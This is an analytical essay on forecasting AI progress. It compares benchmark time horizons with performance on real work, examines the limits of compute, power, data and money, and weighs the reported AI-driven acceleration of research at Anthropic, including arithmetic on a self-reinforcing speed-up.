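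### Naam's 16 minutes and 9 minutes

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses these figures to calculate the 80% horizon, the length of the longest tasks that agents complete at least 80% of the time. He gets about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long. He also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend implies.

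Naam raised the OpenAI figure before comparing it, to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. The adjustment is reasonable and works against his argument. If 10% of the requests were impossible as written, an agent would have to solve 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall, but only 56% to reach 50%. Flawed requests therefore shorten an 80% horizon much more than a 50% one. Naam says the uncertainty in this adjustment hardly affects his conclusions.

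The benchmark-based estimates in this comparison are less certain. They work out to 80% horizons of about nine hours for OpenAI's models and six for Google's, while the longest horizon on Naam's chart of METR's measurements is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. The longer figures come from a rule of thumb that converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into horizons, counting every five points as a doubling.

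Much of the remaining gap could come from differences in whose time is used to measure task length. If OpenAI's estimates refer to people who know the company's code, the difference in speed between contractors and maintainers accounts for a factor of 5 to 18, which would reduce the 33-fold gap to between 2-fold and 7-fold. Even a constant 33-fold gap would be five doublings. At one doubling every 131 days, performance on real work would be about 22 months behind performance on the benchmark.

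Whether it stays constant is harder to settle. A rough check is possible with OpenAI's published rates and METR's formula, which has two unknowns, the 50% horizon $h$ and the steepness $\beta$. The two task lengths supply two equations for each month. Taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths in the two bands gives:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
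| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Steepness $\beta$ | 1.0 | 0.66 |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% time horizon, the task length at which the odds of success are even, grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. That is somewhat slower than the recent rate METR found but faster than its long-run rate. The 80% horizon hardly grew, because the odds of success rose more on longer tasks than on shorter ones. This flattened the curve of success rate against task length, so it reaches 80% only at very short tasks.

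Naam's claim of slow growth at 80% is at least consistent with OpenAI's published totals, although both methods give 16 minutes partly by luck, since his figure includes an upward adjustment. But the 80% row lies far outside the range of the data. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes and its doubling time would drop from 19 months to under 8, while the 50% horizon would barely move. Naam's fuller monthly series may be more reliable, but an 80% horizon is hard to estimate reliably from jobs that people chose, described and changed as they went along.

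OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the index, according to the Russian report. Epoch AI's estimate for leading models generally is 14. At 16.4 points a year and five points per doubling, the 80% horizon should have grown nearly fourfold between March and October. Neither row of the table shows that much growth, which is some evidence that the ability to do real work grew more slowly than test scores implied, as well as being lower.

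Google's figures cover a single period, so they can't show change over time. However, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI has not significantly accelerated the company's research and development from end to end, and that people remain involved even where AI has automated parts of the work.

### Tasks without an answer key

Lee observes that real jobs are harder to score than METR's tasks. They connect to other jobs, their goals can shift halfway through, and people may disagree about whether the work was good. METR tried to measure some work of this kind in the update that Kinniment and colleagues published on 20 November 2026.

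The trend continued on tasks with checkable answers. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. The models did much worse on tasks that require judgment. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

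These results show that models do worse on such tasks, but they can't yet show whether models are also improving more slowly, because a score of zero hides any improvement below the threshold. METR would have to repeat the tasks with later models to find out. There is still good reason to expect slower improvement, because much of the progress since 2024 came from reinforcement learning on problems that a program can check, and no program can check whether a research direction was worth choosing. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the new tasks, was not surprised by the results and said that much more work is needed.

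### Experienced developers, with and without AI

A model that can do a task may still not save anyone time. Suppose it succeeds at half of a developer's one-hour jobs, and the developer does the rest by hand after it fails. If writing the request and checking the result takes 15 minutes, the average job takes 45 minutes, a saving of a quarter. If those steps take 35 minutes, the average job takes 65 minutes, five more than without the model.

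Something similar seems to have happened in a trial METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19% longer when they could use it, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes newer data that suggest a material speed-up from later models, but it gives two reasons why the trial no longer works properly. Some developers refused to take part or withheld some tasks because they expected AI to help and did not want to risk working without it. The trial therefore lost the tasks on which AI was most useful, so its raw results understate the speed-up. Other developers now run several agents at once, which makes it hard to assign their time to a single task.

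The 2025 trial is strong evidence that benchmark scores overstated how useful models then were to experts. The effect seems to have changed from a slowdown to a speed-up within about a year, so the trial isn't evidence of slow growth. The developers in the trial were wrong even about the direction of the effect, which is a reason to be cautious about surveys. In November 2026, the median OpenAI researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep coding agents for three months, but the question was hypothetical.

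### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to ordinary paid work outside software. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 with 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. An agent gets the client's brief and files. Human evaluators then decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

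The best agent at launch managed 2.5%, or about six projects. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

At launch, models of the time scored around 80% on SWE-bench Verified but failed nearly all the freelance projects, which shows how far test scores can exceed the ability to do real work. The growth since then suggests that this ability is also rising quickly. With METR's formula and a $\beta$ of 1, a rise from 2.5% to 41.3% is equivalent to a time horizon that doubles about every 80 days. Even without Fable 5.2, the odds of success rose tenfold in about a year.

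Part of that may reflect better handling of files and design software, which is a one-time gain. Freelance projects also include only work that a client could describe to a stranger in writing, so they leave out much of what METR's judgment tasks test.

### The rates side by side

Expressed as doubling times, the measures look like this. All the figures below the second row are rough calculations from the published percentages.

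| Measure | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| METR's Time Horizon 1.1 | Since 2023 | 131 days |
| METR's November 2026 update | Recent models | About 110 days |
| Tasks inside OpenAI, 50% success | March to October 2026 | About 150 days |
| Tasks inside OpenAI, 80% success | March to October 2026 | Roughly 230 to 570 days |
| Remote Labor Index | October 2025 to November 2026 | About 80 days |

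Almost every comparison with real work shows that models do worse on it than their test scores suggest, often by a factor of ten or more. There is much less evidence that they are also improving more slowly at real work than on tests. That evidence is mainly OpenAI's results at 80% success and the maintainers' reviews of patches, where the lag was within the margin of error for the leading models. The results from freelance projects contradict it. The complaints about hourly pay, small samples and the 50% threshold don't establish a gap of any particular size or a slower rate of improvement. Performance on work that depends on judgment has been measured only once, so its rate of improvement can't yet be calculated.

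## The argument from past pace to future gains

People who expect language models to keep improving quickly often argue from the record. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. The measured ability of the best models has grown at a steady exponential rate.
2. The things that drove this growth, mainly computing power and research, will keep growing for as long as the forecast runs.
3. Further increases in them will buy about as much ability as past increases did.
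4. So ability will keep growing at about the same rate.

The conclusion follows if the premises hold, but they are more likely to hold through next year than through 2035.

### A forecast from February 2018

Someone who had just read the ELMo paper could have made a good forecast of when programs would match humans on SQuAD. At the end of 2016 the best published program scored 77.8 F1, 22.2 points short of perfect. By November 2017 a combination of ELMo programs was 12.6 points short, so the error had shrunk by 43% in about a year. At that rate, it would fall to the human error of 8.8 points in July 2018. Programs passed the human baseline that September.

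Someone forecasting in 2018 could not have predicted that people would get working code by asking for it in English. ELMo was not trained on code, the HumanEval coding benchmark did not appear until 2021, and a series of zero scores would have given no growth rate to extend. Perplexity did have a trend. On the 1 Billion Word Benchmark, the best single model went from 51.3 in 2013 to 30.0 in 2016, and continuing at that rate would give about 15 by 2020. But nothing in 2018 connected a perplexity of 15 with the ability to write a Python function.

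Extending a trend can therefore work for a measure that already exists and still has room to rise, but it cannot predict abilities that nobody is measuring yet. A forecast of time horizons is limited in the same way, because it predicts only the length of tasks that models can complete, and only for the kinds of task in the test.

### Why the start of an S-curve looks exponential

Many things grow exponentially for a while and then level off. In a school of 1,000 pupils, the number who have heard a rumour may double every hour at first, but growth slows as the tellers keep meeting people who already know. A common formula for such an S-curve is

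$$H(t) = \frac{L}{1 + (L/H_0 - 1)\,2^{-t}}$$

where $H_0$ is the starting value, $L$ is the ceiling and $t$ is the time, counted in initial doubling times. The table starts with one pupil.

| Hours | Doubling without limit | S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 |

After five hours the two curves differ by 3%, which a careless count of the pupils would miss. METR's estimates for the strongest models are uncertain by a factor of two or more, so a slowdown might not be visible until the time horizon was about halfway to its ceiling. This is why METR does not fit S-curves to its data. With only the early part of the curve, small differences in the measurements would produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

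The lack of a slowdown so far is thus good evidence that no ceiling lies just above today's models. But we can infer almost nothing from it about a ceiling ten times higher, which models would reach in about 14 months if the horizon kept doubling every 131 days.

The growth has also not been quite steady. On METR's current tasks, the doubling time is 196 days when counted from 2019, but 89 days when counted from 2024. The premise of steady growth is therefore wrong as stated, though it understates recent growth rather than exaggerating it. The premise also covers only tasks with checkable answers. On work that needs judgment, METR has only hints of a trend. Newsroom America reports that METR rates evaluations designed by newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar", up from clearly below it a year earlier. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain hard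 to establish.

### How error grows with distance

Even a trend that continues does not continue exactly. Farmer and Lafond (2015) studied the costs of 53 technologies, many of which fall exponentially, and worked out how wrong a forecast based on the past trend is likely to be. They treat each year's change as the average change plus a random surprise. In its simplest form, the result is

$$\text{typical error} = K\sqrt{\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}}$$

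Here $K$ is the typical size of a year's surprise, $\tau$ is the number of years ahead and $m$ is the number of past yearly changes in the data. The $\tau$ under the root comes from future surprises. The other term comes from error in the estimated trend, and it grows faster because a wrong slope puts the forecast further off every year.

If unexpected changes in a time horizon are typically half a doubling a year (an invented value), a forecast would typically be off by the factors shown in the table.

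| Years ahead | With 6 years of data | With 2 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 14.6 |

The amount of history behind a forecast hardly matters over a year or two, but it matters a lot over ten years. A ten-year forecast based on the fast recent trend is therefore less reliable than one based on the slower long-term trend. Farmer and Lafond's full model also allows surprises to be correlated from one year to the next, and if good years tend to follow good years, the forecast errors are larger still.

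The formula assumes that the underlying growth rate never changes. It accounts for random variation and error in the estimated slope, but not for a ceiling on growth, a war over chip factories or a new method that makes everything faster. The real uncertainty is therefore wider than the table shows.

### From April 2025 to November 2026

One projection can already be checked. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a 50% time horizon of about 110 minutes. METR's latest update came out 583 days later, on 20 November 2026. Doubling every 207 days, the long-run rate that Kwa and colleagues found, gives a projected horizon of about 13 hours by that date (2.8 doublings). Doubling every 131 days gives about 40 hours (4.5 doublings).

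According to The Information, that update found that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The slow projection was too low by a factor of three, and the fast one was about right. Naam criticizes such charts but cites a separate estimate by Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers group 80,000 Hours, that the strongest available models can finish tasks that take a person 30 to 40 hours. Todd derived this figure from Anthropic's benchmark scores, not from tests on tasks of that length.

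This test favors the fast projection, because METR published the 131-day figure in January 2026 and fitted it partly to models released after o3, so nobody could have used it in April 2025. A fairer test starts from Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes in November 2025, and projects a year ahead at the January rate. That gives a horizon of 36 hours, again close to a working week.

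But the tasks changed between measurements. METR measured o3 on its original suite, Opus 4.5 on the January suite, and the latest models on a suite with much longer tasks. METR timed people on few of the long January tasks and estimated the rest, and the human times for the new tasks are also estimates. If the tasks that METR puts at 40 hours would take people only 20, the result falls between the two projections. The distortion that Fithian found does not affect this test, because it affects only times below 30 minutes.

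The choice of rate matters more the further one looks. Starting from 40 hours in November 2026, the three doubling times give these horizons for November 2028:

| Doubling time | Projected horizon | In working time |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 460 hours | 11 weeks |
| 131 days | 1,900 hours | About a year |
| 89 days | 11,800 hours | About six years |

All three come from the same organisation's data. "If the trend continues" is not a forecast until someone says which trend.

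### Power, chips, money and text

Developers can only keep multiplying their training compute if they can get enough electricity, chips, money and text. *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, published by Epoch AI in August 2024, estimates the largest training run that each physical limit would allow by 2030. These are its middle estimates, alongside the training compute of xAI's Grok 4 (July 2025), which was about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

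| Limit | Largest training run (FLOP) | Multiple of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 × 10²⁹ | 400 |
| Chip production | 9 × 10²⁹ | 1,800 |
| Training data, including images and video | 2 × 10³⁰ | 4,000 |
| Delays within the network | 3 × 10³¹ | 60,000 |

The last limit exists because each training step must pass through the model's layers in order, which takes time no matter how many chips share the work. Power is the tightest limit. Epoch AI expected single sites to have 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, enough for between 10²⁸ and 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and thought linking several sites could allow more. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, it will reach the power limit in spring 2029.

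The supply of text looks tighter if one counts only what people have written. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues, also at Epoch AI, estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public text is about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Llama 3.1 405B used 5% of that. At Hoffmann's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the rule $C \approx 6ND$ becomes $C \approx 0.3D^2$, so training a model on the entire stock would take 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If training compute grows 5-fold a year, runs will reach that size around the start of 2028. Villalobos and colleagues give a range of 2026 to 2032. After that, larger runs could no longer simply use more of the web, but training could continue, since developers already use text written by other models and reinforcement learning depends more on problems than on prose.

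Money is the hardest limit to overcome. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year. If they keep rising at that rate, the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have to grow from $30.4 billion in December 2025 to $4.6 trillion by December 2029 for training to take up the same share of revenue. That is roughly 4% of current world output. After two more years at the same rate, the revenue needed would be nearly half of current world output.

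So far revenue has kept up. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of 8-fold a year in early 2026. Investors can also fund spending that exceeds revenue for a while, but they cannot fund spending a hundred times as large as revenue.

METR examined Anthropic's internal data in fall 2026 and found no sign that a shortage of compute, data or better methods would slow progress in the next 12 months. According to Infobae, METR said it was not confident in this conclusion and that its understanding of these obstacles had changed several times during the work. thezvi notes that Anthropic removed the analysis of the obstacles from the public version.

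The premise about inputs looks fairly safe for a year or two and plausible until about 2029. After that it looks doubtful, unless AI itself makes the economy much larger.

Hitting the money limit would slow progress without stopping it. If spending stopped growing and training runs got no longer, chips would still improve, so compute would grow 1.5-fold a year instead of 5-fold. If better methods and data kept cutting the compute needed for a given ability 10-fold a year, which was Anson Ho's best guess, combined growth would drop from 50-fold to 15-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, that is about a third slower, so a time horizon that doubles every 131 days would instead double about every 190. With a 2-fold yearly cut, the low end of Ho's range, it would double about every 275 days. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because researchers need compute to find better methods.

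### Whether the next increase buys as much

A steady supply of compute only produces steady progress if a tenfold increase next year does as much as one did last year. Part of the recent pace came from changes that developers can make only once. The largest was probably the rapid growth of reinforcement learning, which started from almost nothing. Suppose a model's pretraining costs 100 units and its reinforcement learning costs 1:

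| Reinforcement learning | Pretraining | Total cost | Increase in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 101 | |
| 10 | 100 | 110 | 9% |
| 100 | 100 | 200 | 82% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1,100 | 450% |

Suppose the rest of a model's training takes 100 units of compute. Raising reinforcement learning from 1 unit to 10 adds only about 9% to the total, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 multiplies the total by 5.5, which takes a year of growth at the usual pace. Once reinforcement learning makes up a large part of the total, it can grow no faster than the total does. Josh You of Epoch AI pointed this out in May 2025 and thought the limit could be about a year away.

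The philosopher Toby Ord adds that reinforcement learning teaches a model little for the computation it uses. In pretraining, the model can compare its prediction with the correct answer at every token, whereas in reinforcement learning on checkable problems it may write thousands of tokens and learn only whether the result was right. Longer tasks require more computation to get each result, and agents now work on tasks that run for hours or days. Ord estimated in 2025, from the charts OpenAI published for o1, that ten times as much reinforcement learning raised scores about as much as letting the model reason for three times as long.

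Longer reasoning is the cheaper way to raise a score, but the user pays for it on every task, whereas a developer pays for training once. Ord concludes that some of the progress since 2024 comes from higher spending per answer, and that this cannot continue for long at the same rate.

On some tasks, models could use much more computation and still cost less than an engineer. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt the biology toolkit gotree for $251, a job the researchers thought would take an engineer at least two weeks. At $75 an hour, two weeks of work costs $6,000, more than twenty times what the model cost. Not every task has such a large margin, and a company short of chips may be unable to serve requests that need so much computation at any price.

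Some observers also predicted that METR's trend would fall back to a slower rate in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning became a large share of compute. This had not happened as of November 2026, though it still could in 2027. The latest doubling time is about 110 days, and OpenAI's perplexity figures suggest that pretraining started to contribute again just as the easy growth in reinforcement learning should have been ending.

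A more general reply to Ord is that progress has always come from one-off gains. Fine-tuned transformers, prompting at large scale, training on human preferences, long reasoning and agents each gave a boost that then levelled off, and a series of such S-curves, starting one after another, can add up to something close to an exponential. This describes the past fairly, but it makes the premise depend on another such idea arriving. Five such changes since 2018 is about one every 21 months. If they arrive at random at that rate, the chance that any given two years will bring none is about one in three. That estimate is very rough, because which changes to count is a matter of judgment.

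### Anthropic's doubled pace

Progress might slow down for these reasons, but there is also evidence that it has recently sped up and that AI is the cause. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports on 11 weeks that METR's researchers spent with the company's internal data and staff. They found that the scores of Anthropic's models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising 1.9 times as fast around October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. AP quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made as much progress in a year as it had "between October 2023 and October 2025".

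METR's overall judgment is a little less precise than the statistics. It thinks the company is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It credits AI with about 80% of the speed-up, mostly through helping researchers rather than working on its own.

Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He accepted that removing the details makes METR's work harder to check. Mother Jones reports that critics question how well METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation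 it depends on.

Some of the visible evidence is weak. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR largely discounted these estimates. A programmer who writes code 12 times faster still has to wait for experiments to finish, so the company as a whole speeds up much less.

Ord objects that the scores may partly reflect a one-off jump, because Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors and larger runs usually bring one. Rodriguez, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, calls this the strongest objection she has seen. After allowing for the jump, the line is only about 1.4 times as steep as before. That figure is outside METR's interval, but the interval measures the noise around one steeper line and does not allow for a jump.

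Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the test scores were never METR's main reason, only the part it was allowed to publish. This may well be true, but readers cannot see the rest of the evidence. A better reply is that METR saw the company's figures on training compute and confidently ruled out faster compute growth as the cause. METR's series also includes three unreleased models that are stronger than any public one, which makes a single jump at Mythos less likely.

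Anthropic's speed-up also looks smaller when one compares its models with those of other companies. Anthropic may have been catching up, which can double a company's pace without the field as a whole moving any faster. METR mentions another possibility, that rivals had tuned their models more closely to the tests.

### How much of it comes from AI

The forecast depends on what caused the speed-up. A speed-up caused by higher spending will end when spending stops growing, but one caused by AI might strengthen as AI improves. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think faster growth in spending and other resources probably accounts for a large part of the speed-up, though they do not settle how much AI contributed.

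Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, reaches a more definite answer. He uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which progress depends on research labour, human or AI, and on the compute available for experiments:

$$\text{progress} \propto \text{labour}^{0.55} \times \text{compute}^{0.45}$$

If AI doubles the useful labour at a company, progress rises only 1.46-fold, because the company has no more compute than before to test the extra ideas. It therefore has a strong incentive to buy more. If it doubles its compute as well, progress doubles, but labour accounts for only 55% of the logarithmic gain. Splitting METR's 80% in that proportion leaves 44% for AI labour, which matches Tadepalli's own conclusion that the share is below half. This does not conflict with METR's finding about training compute, because compute for experiments is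 a separate budget.

The size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both disputed. The table combines the differing estimates to show how much faster AI alone would have made Anthropic's progress.

| AI's share of the speed-up | If the pace rose 1.4-fold | If it rose 1.9-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (METR) | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 50% (just above Tadepalli's figure) | 1.2 | 1.45 |

According to thezvi, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year and was among those the report surprised. If both sceptical readings are right, the result is about what he expected, though none of the four figures is 1.0, which would mean no speed-up.

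Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in October 2026. Its internal index had risen at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of its production code, and it attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more compute and investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's role in building its own successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International. Both statements can be true. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI could contribute a great deal and still only keep the pace from falling. The interview remark is also weaker evidence than the index, even though outsiders cannot inspect the index.

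### If the speed-up feeds on itself

If better AI speeds up AI research, the next improvement comes sooner and speeds up research again. The subtitle of Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) gives the extreme case, in which a "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year. Shlegeris puts the chance of that at about one in three.

The arithmetic behind such a short time is simple. Call two years of progress at the old rate one round. Anthropic's latest round took one year. If each round takes half as long as the one before, the next takes six months, then three months, then six weeks, and all future rounds together take less than a year. In general, if each round takes $r$ times as long as the last, the total in years, counting the round just finished, is

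$$1 + r + r^2 + r^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

The sum is two years if $r$ = 0.5, with one year already over, and five years if $r$ = 0.8. If $r$ = 1, the sum has no limit, and progress continues at twice the old rate. No real process fits infinitely many rounds into a year, so $r$ must eventually rise, and the dispute is over how soon.

Compute is an obvious candidate. Training compute grew 25-fold during a round that took two years. At the same 5-fold yearly growth, it would grow 2.2-fold in a six-month round and 1.2-fold in a six-week one. In each successive round, better ideas would have to make up for more missing compute, and less compute would be available to test them. If Tadepalli's formula is roughly right, $r$ cannot stay at 0.5 for long unless AI's contribution to research labour grows extremely fast.

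The history of the trend gives little help. Kwa and colleagues fitted a hyperbola, the kind of curve such compounding produces, to the time horizons of models released up to March 2025. METR reports that an ordinary exponential fitted much better, but those models came out before the speed-up began.

The only estimate of $r$ so far, about 0.5, comes from one company. Anthropic will complete another round by about April 2027 if the ratio holds, or in October if the company only keeps its present pace.
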